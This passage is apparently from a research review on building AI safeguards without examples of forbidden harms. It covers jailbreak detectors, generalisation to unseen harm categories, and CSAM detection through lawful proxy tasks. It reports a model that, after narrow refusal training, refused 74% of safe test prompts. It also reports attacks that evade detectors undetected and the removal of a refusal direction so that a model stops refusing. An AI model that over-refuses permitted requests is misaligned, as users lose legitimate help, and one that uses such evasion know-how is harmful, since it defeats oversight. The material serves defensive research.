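A detector that needs no training may still need harmful examples. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) scores prompts by how uncertain a frozen model's predictions are at a fixed set of layers. But it defines the task as finding a scoring rule that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts, which requires examples of both.

A detector may also depend on harmful data through the training of the model it protects. MTK and the detector by Chen and colleagues both use activations from models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, and usually to refuse harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute their signal to this training, saying that a jailbreak moves from a region where the model would refuse to one where it complies. Neither paper compares models with and without refusal training, so nobody knows how much of the signal would remain for a harm that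 the model never learned to refuse.

Ganguly and colleagues come closest to benign-only training, because they use general embedding models and fit the detector without harmful text. Their tests may still overstate the detector's performance, because two of the four measures depend on the other prompts in the test batch. These measures draw a ball around the new prompt that just reaches its nearest neighbours in that batch, then check whether any harmless reference prompts fall inside. In a batch of similar harmful prompts, the balls are small and contain few harmless prompts, so every prompt looks abnormal. A single harmful prompt in a batch of ordinary traffic would have a larger ball and could look normal.

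### Harm or odd form

Ganguly and colleagues' results are consistent with a detector that mainly recognises unusual text. Their harmless test prompts are all instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector could score well there by telling posts from instructions, without recognising anything offensive. On BeaverTails, where harmful requests read much more like ordinary instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.61, or 0.73 for the mixture version. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, scored 0.85.

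The same problem affects the paper's claim about languages. A detector fitted to English prompts kept an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in fourteen languages, which the paper attributes to a "language-agnostic geometric signature" of harm. But the harmless prompts in the comparison came from the same English-language sources as the training data, so a detector that flagged all non-English text would do equally well on the other thirteen languages. A better test would include harmless posts and harmless non-English prompts.

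AdvBench is evidence against this, because its requests are direct and the AUROC was still 0.96. But the requests closely resemble one another, so the batch effect may have raised the AUROC.

Chen and colleagues offer better evidence that a detector can respond to harm itself. Their harmless data include the safe parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, so format alone cannot separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. On GPT-oss 20B, the first version's AUROC was 0.97 on jailbreaks and averaged 0.90 over jailbreaks, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, which implies an average of about 0.87 on the last two. On Gemma 4 26B, the same calculation also gives 0.87, slightly above the AUROC on jailbreaks.

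It is less clear what this detector responds to. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses activate nearly the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on all six models, and differ mainly in how strongly those features activate. This finding is partly a result of the detector's design, which keeps only features that are common in safe data and so probably excluded any feature specific to harm before the comparison.

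Harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects are a harder case. Chen and colleagues' detector often flagged two collections of unfamiliar but ordinary texts, one made up of sentences about everyday situations to complete and the other of requests for help. When the researchers added these texts to the harmless side of the test, the AUROC of the detector's first version fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and it was worse than chance on three of the six models.

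To correct this, Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe cases, about 3,000, and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. Using only about ten labelled examples of each kind brought it to between 0.73 and 0.89. The rescaling needs only each example's score, cluster and label, so a partner with lawful access to the material could in principle compute and share only these.

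Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper asking how shoplifters work, test whether a detector raises false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of such questions from the OR-Bench benchmark and caught 95% of jailbreaks. However, 200 of the 800 benign prompts in its bank also came from OR-Bench. Zhang and colleagues also excluded every question that the model refused, arguing that a detector built on the model's activations could not be expected to pass it. This removed the questions most likely to cause false alarms. On the same benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues report false alarm rates of 22% and 25% for the two versions of their detector at 95% detection, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained on harmful examples.

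All ten of MTK's test sets consist of jailbreaks, so its results provide little evidence about harmful requests in ordinary words. MTK detects a jailbreak by its movement from malicious neighbours to benign ones. A plain harmful request that stays among malicious neighbours might also stand out, but a harmful question that resembles a chemistry student's homework may have benign neighbours from the start.

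### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can search for prompts that jailbreak the model and look normal. Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks on four earlier detectors. On average, 60% of the attempts on Llama 2 and 88% of those on Vicuna, another open-weight model, succeeded without being flagged. For MTK, the figures were 17% and 13%.

MTK is harder to attack this way because ranks change in jumps, so the attacker cannot lower the score by following its gradient and must optimise an approximation instead. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations at nine strengths each, and the most successful combination evaded detection in 19% of attempts. They designed all three themselves and built them on a single type of jailbreak. They concede that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activations among those of benign prompts at every layer.

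Chen and colleagues' detector failed against an attack that did not try to evade it and searched only for prompts that would stop the model from refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. Zhang and colleagues included the same family of attacks among the ten they tested and report an AUROC of 0.94 for it on Llama 3 8B, so a different detector can detect such prompts. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their detector is robust against attackers who adapt to it, and they advise against using such detectors alone in place of supervised ones.

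## Generalising from known harms to an unseen one

Developers may lawfully hold examples of some harms, such as malware and fraud attempts. One-class detection does not use these examples, but other methods train a defence on them and rely on it to stop a harm for which the developer cannot collect any. In experiments, this often works when the unseen harm resembles the known ones, but it can fail badly when it does not. This training also tends to make models refuse harmless requests.

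### Open-set recognition

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data. An open-set classifier can also label an input as belonging to none of them. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally defined the problem. The training data contains examples of a class of interest and of some other classes, and the test data adds new classes. The classifier must accept the class of interest and reject all others, whether or not they appeared in training.

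In one-class detection, the developer has examples of only one class. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A blurred photograph of a dog may come from a different distribution but still belong to a known class.

Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A support vector machine puts a flat boundary between them and labels everything on one side "dog", including a raccoon, although most of that side contains no training examples. They call this danger open space risk, and suggest measuring it as

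R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the recogniser accepts x and 0 elsewhere, S is a large ball around the training examples of the class of interest, and O is the part of S far from known data. The risk is the share of the accepted space that lies far from any known data. Training minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of errors on the training examples. The paper's method adds a second plane to the support vector machine, so that it accepts the slab between two planes instead of half the space.

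A safeguard built this way should take benign traffic as its class of interest and known harms as the other classes, because it will then reject an unseen harm that lies far from the benign examples. Making harm the class of interest would be dangerous, because the safeguard would treat only inputs close to known harms as harmful.

Scheirer and colleagues also measure how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

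The target classes are those the system must identify. A classifier trained to identify ten kinds of harm has an openness of 2% if it encounters those ten and one more, and 57% if it encounters those ten and ninety more. The formula counts all classes equally, so openness can be low even when the one missing class is CSAM.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015) adapted open-set recognition to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Softmax, the last step of a deep classifier, turns the classifier's scores into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes. As Boult et al. (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown", and rejecting only inputs whose top probability is low would miss some unfamiliar inputs, because networks give them a high probability.

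OpenMax replaces softmax with the following procedure:

1. Run the trained network on its training examples and record each activation vector, the list of class scores just before softmax.
2. For each class, average the vectors of the examples that the network classified correctly.
3. Measure how far those examples lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
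4. For a new input, measure the distance to the averages of the few top-scoring classes. The fitted distributions turn each distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
5. Lower the scores of those classes according to their outlier probabilities, and add the amount removed to the score of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the top probability is too low.

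Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 8, 3 and 1. Softmax assigns the first class a probability of 99%. If the input has an 80% chance of being an outlier for that class, and OpenMax revises only the top score, it moves 6.4 of the 8 points to "unknown" and leaves 1.6. Softmax then assigns "unknown" a probability of 96%.

OpenMax relies on related classes responding together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, so an image that scores highly for "hammerhead" without raising those scores stands out. Bendale and Boult warn that OpenMax can miss an unknown class that is closely related to a known one, such as another kind of shark. A safeguard with this weakness would still block an unseen harm that it mistook for fraud, but would let through one that it mistook for chemistry homework.

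### Outlier exposure

OpenMax adds a rejection rule to a finished network. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, change the training instead. They borrow a set of outliers from elsewhere and train the network to be unsure about them. For a classifier that gives class c the probability f_c(x), the loss is

L = E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)]

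The first average is over ordinary training examples x with correct class y, and the second is over the borrowed outliers x′. There are k classes, and λ sets the weight of the second average, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/k. With ten classes, the second average is 2.3 if the probabilities are all equal and 6.2 if the network gives one class 99.1% and the others 0.1% each. After training, the system flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

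Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with a borrowed set of anomalies significantly improved detection of anomalies absent from that set, in both images and text. A version of the method for density models also reduced their tendency to assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. The benefit depended on the characteristics of the borrowed set.

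Training on borrowed outliers helps when a network can only tell them from normal data by using features that also distinguish the unseen anomalies. Random noise is a poor choice for photographs, because a network can spot it by its texture without learning anything about content. Varied outliers that resemble normal data leave fewer such shortcuts. For a chatbot, training on fluent requests for help with fraud should therefore work better than training on gibberish, although it may still help little with a very different harm.

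Developers of language-model safety classifiers usually label all the harms they have collected "unsafe" and train the classifier to predict that label. This training does not guarantee that the classifier will also label a new kind of harm "unsafe".

### Tests that hold out a category

Researchers can test this by removing one kind of harm from the training data and then checking whether the classifier catches it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed four randomly chosen topics from WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on everything. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, as the dataset's labelling suggests, F1 also gives the detection rate:

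| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Implied detection rate, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98%, 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82%, 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97%, 100% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77%, 45% |

Three topics lost almost nothing. Copyright is probably different because a request to reproduce a book need not mention anything menacing, and it is wrong because of who owns the rights. A developer who had tested only the other three topics would have had no warning of this failure.

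*PolicyMem* (2026) reports a similarly small loss for a system that compares each case with a stored memory of safety policies. Its AUROC averaged 0.958 in ordinary tests and 0.930 when the researchers left out one of five taxonomies (lists of harm categories) and tested the system on it. But taxonomies from different organisations tend to cover many of the same harms, so leaving one out is an easier test than leaving out a harm entirely.

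The loss is larger when the test prompts come from a dataset the classifier was not trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input) on 18 datasets of attacks and benign text. Under standard testing, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 across the four main language models Fomin tested.

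This is partly because datasets have recognisable styles. Fomin trained a classifier that identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Since many datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, a probe can score well by learning their styles. Common remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that such probes can learn a prompt's phrasing instead of its harmfulness. Their probes scored above 98% on the kind of data they had trained on, but caught only 0% to 43% of prompts from two unfamiliar harmful datasets. The researchers replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent, such as baking bread, and kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When a language model reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered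 to between 83% and 100%. Each probe had trained on only one harmful dataset, which may be why these results are much worse than Fomin's.

Variety in the known harms seems to help a defence generalise to an unseen one. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. The paper reports training a separate model on each of six categories of harm and testing it on the others. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

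Some tests of "new" categories give the system more help than a developer could provide for an unseen harm. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to detect when unsafe content fits none of the categories on a list. With half the categories deleted from the list, its F1 was between 57 and 68, compared with 15 to 57 for two commercial models. But the training data still contained examples of the deleted categories. *SafeVision* (2025) tested an image classifier on eight categories missing from its training set, including gambling and guns, but supplied a written policy and four text examples.

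### Refusal that spreads too far

Training a model to refuse requests on one narrow topic can lead it to refuse harmful requests on other topics. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. They then tested it on three general collections of harmful requests. They measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

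| | Before | After training on political refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe replies, average of three general collections | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The fall in unsafe replies does not by itself show that the model generalised well, because a model that refused everything would do even better on that measure. The XSTest result suggests that much of what the model learned was to refuse anything that sounded risky. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the safety gain cannot be separated from the rise in over-refusal.

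Training on more kinds of harm may prevent much of this over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues quote results for ThinkSafe, a similar method that trains the same model on many kinds of harm. The resulting model gave unsafe replies to 5.6% of requests, averaged over the same three collections, and refused 1.2% of XSTest prompts. Those harms were not held out of training, so the result doesn't show that a model can refuse an unseen harm while refusing so few harmless prompts.

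Another remedy is to train on benign requests that resemble harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful political prompts into pairs on the same subject, one harmful and one benign. In a separate run, adding about 5,000 of the benign prompts reduced over-refusal on unseen pairs from 33% to 4%, but the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 8% to 12%.

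For CSAM, a developer could write benign training examples, such as questions from parents, teachers and lawyers about protecting children. Training on these would reduce over-refusal, but the developer would need realistic harmful requests to measure how much it had weakened the model's defences.

### The shared refusal direction

A model may use the same internal mechanism for every refusal, which would explain this spread. Arditi and colleagues proposed a simple version of this idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They treated the resulting vector, r, as the direction of refusal.

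They then edited the activations x while the model ran. Removing the component along r,

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1,

largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding r made it refuse harmless ones. If one direction controls all refusals, training that strengthens the link between harmful content and that direction could affect harms missing from the training data.

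Later work complicates this account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another, a cosine of 0.5 means that the shared part accounts for half of each direction's squared length.

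Even so, pushing activations along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other corrections. Wollschläger et al. (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao et al. (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

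The separation between harmfulness and refusal weakens the case for relying on a shared refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that incomplete questions and harmful requests trigger partly the same refusal mechanism, although an incomplete question isn't harmful. A shared mechanism can therefore explain how a model refuses without explaining which requests trigger the refusal. An unseen harm will trigger it only if the model represents that harm as similar to the harms it has learned to refuse.

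### Do the forbidden harms share the right features?

The case for relying on known harms has three premises: harms share features, the model has learned those features, and the unseen harm has them too. Training must also make the defence depend on those features, and it failed to do so for the probes that flagged requests about baking bread.

The best evidence that harms share features comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for benign tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Removing weights identified from malware requests also affected hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded prompts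 that belonged to both the source and the test category, so shared prompts don't explain the result.

But harms also have features of their own. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish ten categories of harm from a single activation, with an average AUROC of 0.937. A defence trained on some harms may depend on features specific to those harms or on features shared with others, and the copyright result shows that the shared features are not always enough.

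There is also evidence that models have learned features of harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy for probes on 55 subcategories of harm. But each probe used only ten harmful prompts and ten from a general instruction dataset, so it might have learned differences in phrasing rather than harm.

Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that safety training creates much of the shared structure. Harmful and benign abilities were easier to separate in models with safety training than in the same models before it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the researchers could not separate the two after disabling refusal. If training on many harms gives them a shared structure inside the model, a harm missing from that training may not share it.

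The premise that the forbidden harm shares features with known harms is the hardest to check, because checking it requires examples of the forbidden harm. A blunt request for something abusive probably resembles other abusive requests. But some harmful requests look ordinary, which is also a problem for one-class detection.

A developer can lower a model's refusal threshold to catch harms that only weakly resemble the known ones, but over-refusal limits how far it can go. Suppose the model scores requests on a single shared harm feature. Known harms score 1.0, a nurse's question about overdoses scores 0.7 and the unseen harm scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops the known harms but misses the unseen one. Any threshold low enough to catch the unseen harm would also make the model refuse the nurse, whose question scores higher.

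Held-out tests may also make all three premises look safer than they are. Researchers remove a category from the data used to train the classifier or the refusals, but the model's pretraining text usually includes discussion of that category. The model may also have learned to refuse it during earlier safety training. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave safe replies to about three quarters of the general harmful requests before López-Ávila and colleagues trained it. A stricter test would also remove the category from pretraining and all safety training, which none of these experiments did.

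How much a test on a held-out category overstates the method's performance on an unseen harm depends on the harm. News reports, laws and research discuss child sexual abuse, so a language model can learn something about the subject without seeing any CSAM, much as it can for a held-out category such as fraud. That knowledge may help it recognise a plainly worded request, but it gives an image classifier no examples of what the material looks like. For a classified weapon design, public text may describe the general subject but omit the details that need protecting. A crime that nobody has yet committed may not be described anywhere.

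## Detecting a forbidden image through lawful proxy tasks

Developers can train detectors for proxy tasks on public collections of age-labelled faces, adult pornography or household rooms. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "proxy tasks" and set out a five-step protocol for using them. Researchers ask the police what distinguishes CSAM, define a lawful task and a public benchmark for it, test existing methods, and design a better one. The police then run the finished model on real CSAM and report the results, which help researchers choose the next task.

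Lawful data can still raise ethical problems. Coelho and colleagues note that several groups have built age-estimation datasets from photographs of children, and that UNICEF strongly advises against collecting such photographs online without consent.

### Joining two detectors

Most systems of the past decade look for a child, for nudity or pornography, or for both. *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial* (Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for both. One network finds the faces in a picture, a second estimates the age of each face, and a third estimates the probability that the picture is pornographic. The system flags the picture if at least one face looks younger than 20 and the probability is above 0.6. The age limit is 20 because the age estimator is wrong by 2.5 years on average. Morais and colleagues had no CSAM, so they could measure false alarms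 but not the detection rate.

Suppose one detector recognises the child in 94% of forbidden images and another recognises the sexual content in 95%. The first figure is close to the detection rate of the best child detector tested in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), which was 93.9% on lawful pictures, with a false alarm rate of 35%.

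Out of every hundred forbidden images, the first detector misses six and the second misses five. A system that flags an image only when both detectors flag it misses any image that either one misses. If the second detector's five misses are among the first's six, the system misses six images and catches 94%. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, it misses eleven and catches 89%. If the misses are independent, it catches 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89.3%. In general, for detection rates a and b, the joint rate lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

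Overlapping misses therefore help this kind of system. The greater danger is that both detection rates are lower on forbidden images than on the lawful pictures used to measure them:

| Each detector's rate on forbidden images | Misses never overlap | Misses independent | Misses overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 95% | 89% | 89.3% | 94% |
| 80% and 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 60% and 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |

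There are two reasons to expect both rates to fall together. First, poor lighting, low resolution or an unusual camera angle can hide both a person's age and the content of the scene. Second, neither model is trained on the two concepts together. An age estimator learns from ordinary portraits, and a pornography detector from pictures of adults. If children appear only among the pornography detector's harmless examples, it may even learn to treat a child's presence as a sign that a picture is harmless.

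One early result suggests that the fall can be large. In 2018 Macedo and colleagues combined a ready-made pornography detector with their own age estimator. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system caught 64.6% of the CSAM in real material held by Brazil's Federal Police. Two independent detectors that each caught 80% would do about as well if both had to flag an image.

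Requiring both detectors to fire reduces false alarms on most pictures, but much less on pictures that contain one of the two concepts. On adult pornography, the second detector fires almost every time, so the false alarm rate depends on the child detector. If that detector wrongly fired on 35% of such pictures, the joint system would flag about a third of the pictures on a lawful adult site. On family photographs, the child detector fires correctly, so the false alarm rate depends on the nudity detector.

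### Indoor scenes, tested by the police

Police experts use more than age and nudity to judge an image, including the room and the objects in it. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to look for other useful signals by describing a police dataset without showing it to anyone. Ready-made models record simple facts about the images, such as which objects are present, and the researchers publish only totals and correlations. They withhold the more detailed features that a neural network computes, because someone might use them to recreate the images.

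They applied this method to RCPD, a dataset of 2,138 pictures that the Brazilian police hold for testing detectors. It contains 836 CSAM images, 286 pictures of adult pornography and about a thousand harmless pictures. The results supported earlier claims that abuse images tend to be taken indoors, and also showed that the people in RCPD are overwhelmingly light-skinned, whereas the most commonly reported victims in Brazil are black and brown girls. A detector that does well on RCPD may therefore not do as well on images of many victims.

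In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise eight kinds of scene chosen with police advice, such as bedrooms and swimming pools. On public photographs, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each class) was 71.6%. The researchers then sent the model to the Federal Police, whose agents tested it on 392 indoor images they had labelled from their own collection. Balanced accuracy fell to 36.7%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

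Valois and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the people in the pictures. Few of the public photographs of rooms contained people, and those that did were concentrated in certain classes, so the network learned to associate people with dressing rooms and children with children's rooms. These associations caused errors on abuse images, which all contain people. A pornography detector or an age estimator could fail in the same way if it relied on a pattern that holds only in lawful pictures.

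Coelho and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with few-shot learning. Their network learns from public pictures how to compare two images, then classifies a new image by comparing it with five labelled examples of each class. Its weights never change in response to CSAM. Balanced accuracy on scenes in police images was 43.4% when the examples were public photographs and 63.4% when they came from the police collection. The second figure is probably higher in part because the network then had only six scenes to choose from.

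A Federal Police agent collaborated on these tests, which also measured whether scene features could identify CSAM itself. On RCPD, given five example images of CSAM and five of other material, the network caught 91% of the CSAM. But its accuracy was 65.4% on equal numbers of the two, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the other images. It could help an investigator decide what to look at first on a seized computer, but a platform could not use it to screen uploads.

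### What training on real material adds

Ernesto and colleagues combined six proxy tasks: nudity, objects, body pose, scene, age with perceived gender, and skin tone. Networks trained for these tasks turn each picture into a list of features, which a small model called XGBoost uses to identify CSAM. The networks need no abuse material, but XGBoost was trained on features from several hundred real CSAM images in RCPD, and the police handled all the data.

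Ernesto and colleagues also replaced the six tasks with DINO, a general-purpose image network trained for none of them. They compare both versions with earlier systems tested on RCPD:

| System | CSAM used to build it | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedo and colleagues, nudity and age | None | 79.8% | 64.6% |
| Coelho and colleagues, scenes | Five example images per trial | 65.4% | 91.0% |
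| Ernesto and colleagues, six proxy tasks | Several hundred images | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Ernesto and colleagues, DINO | Several hundred images | 87.0% | 85.5% |

The comparison is rough because the last two accuracies are balanced and the first is not. The paper's headline figure, a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, comes from the data used to choose the best combination of tasks. On pictures set aside for the final test, that combination had a balanced accuracy of 87.0% and caught 84.0% of the CSAM. This implies a false alarm rate of 10%, which is far too high for screening a large platform's uploads.

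The labelled real images seem to matter more than the choice of proxy tasks. DINO did almost as well as the six tasks together, and on the final test it caught slightly more CSAM (86.5%) with more false alarms. The scene network from Coelho and colleagues, which Ernesto and colleagues reused, had reached an accuracy of 65.4% with five examples per class. With XGBoost trained on hundreds of real images, the same network's features reached 85.7% on the validation data. An ensemble of the six tasks with no training on CSAM would test this directly, but Ernesto and colleagues leave that to future work.

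The dataset also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Nudity features alone reached 90.5% on the data used to choose between models, while age and gender features reached between 52% and 59%, against 50% for chance. RCPD has so little adult pornography that a detector could do well while ignoring age. One that flagged all 836 CSAM images and all 286 pictures of adult pornography, and nothing else, would have a balanced accuracy of 89%, but it would be useless on a site with mostly adult pornography. Ernesto and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may favour nudity detection.

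Authorised bodies can also train a whole classifier on confirmed CSAM. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) say that such classifiers can recognise abuse that proxy methods miss, for example when no face is visible, but they give no detection rates to support the comparison. They count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM and report that Thorn's and Google's account for most of the use that platforms disclose. They also say that an engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out how well it performs, or even whether it uses real material or proxies.

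Ernesto and colleagues cite published accuracies of 88%, 92.7% and 93.1% from three other academic groups, but each group used its own restricted dataset, so nobody can tell whether the differences come from the detectors or the images.

Authorised access has limits too. For *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter and colleagues (2024) worked with a Polish hotline, ran their models on an isolated server and saw only overall results. One category of CSAM had fewer than 50 images. According to Coelho and colleagues, Britain forbids anyone, including the police, to train models on its national police database of abuse images. An attacker might recover training images from a model's weights, so Ernesto and colleagues can share their proxy networks but not the small model trained on police data. They add that offenders could use a public classifier to search for CSAM.

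Some researchers are trying to share more information without sharing the images. *Attention over scene graphs* converts each image into a graph of its objects and their relationships, then classifies the graph. Ernesto and colleagues report that this method had a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on RCPD and caught 76.6% of the CSAM. *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026) since introduces a dataset that represents abuse images by their structure, so that more researchers can work on the problem.

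### Hard cases

**Family and medical photographs.** Bath and beach pictures can show a child and a lot of bare skin without being abusive. Morais and colleagues found that their pornography detector tended to flag pictures with a lot of exposed skin. A police expert examined the nudity features used by Ernesto and colleagues and found that they placed girls in swimwear closer to adult pornography than boys in swimwear, so families with daughters may face more false accusations. Kale and colleagues give children's medical images as an example of concepts that are hard to separate. The age and nudity detectors may both be right about such a picture even though it is lawful. None of the police collections described above has a category for medical photographs.

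**Young-looking adults and older adolescents.** With an age limit of 20, a system flags a 22-year-old it estimates to be 19 as a possible minor and misses a 17-year-old it estimates to be 21. Raising the limit catches more children but also flags more adults. People find these cases hard too. Laranjeira and colleagues cite research in which police experts often disagreed, especially about older adolescents. Some organisations require three reviewers to agree, but Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, who interviewed 14 experts, say little is known about how this works in practice. RCPD avoids much of the difficulty because it defines CSAM as involving only children up to 13, so the results above do not show how well a system detects the abuse of older children.

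**Images without faces.** The system built by Morais and colleagues lets through every picture in which it finds no face. They say that this would be unacceptable in real use and suggest sending such pictures to a human reviewer. RCPD's creators estimate that 10% of its images lack a visible face. If the same were true of forbidden images, and the two detectors independently caught 94% and 95% of the rest, the joint detection rate would fall from 89% to 80%. The share may be higher among the CSAM, because the police expert found a large group of images, most of them CSAM, in which faces were missing or hard to detect. Body pose, objects and scene can still provide evidence in these cases, which is a good reason to use more than two tasks.

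**Drawings and AI-generated images.** Coelho and colleagues' network recognised drawings well as a separate category, probably because they look so different from photographs. But recognising a drawing does not establish whether it shows abuse, and the law on such drawings differs between countries. Photorealistic AI images are a more urgent problem. RCPD dates from 2018, before today's image generators, so results on it don't show how well a detector works on their output. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) looks for the add-on files used to produce such images, instead of the images themselves.

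## Harms composed of two lawful concepts

A detector can check an image for a child and for sexual content separately, then combine the two results. A generative model can also combine two concepts that it saw only separately in training, which is called concept fusion. An image generator could therefore produce CSAM even if its developer had removed every CSAM image from the training set.

US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18, a definition that combines two concepts. Large web collections contain many lawful pictures of children and often adult pornography. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a developer who relies on filtering the data must remove at least one of the two concepts, not only the pictures that combine them. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes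 adult sexual content. This is one of a set of recommendations that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others have pledged to follow.

### When models combine what they saw apart

Most image generators are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from captioned pictures, and they make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a prompt. The prompt doesn't have to match any training caption. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that trained diffusion models already encode combinations of familiar parts that never appeared together in training.

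Fusion does not always work, however. For *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained small models from scratch on drawings of simple shapes, so they knew which combinations each model had seen. In one experiment they left out some pairings of shape and colour. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models got about 40% of the missing pairings right. They got between 59% and 100% right with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve the results.

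The models combined other skills poorly. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a shape and a number of objects that had not been paired in training, the models drew the right shape only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the possible pairings. Models also struggled to go beyond the range of their training data. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw one with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27.

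Web collections show children in a wide variety of settings, and variety helped fusion most in these experiments. But the experiments used geometric drawings, and the paper does not establish how far the result carries over to natural images.

### Blonde hair and eyeglasses

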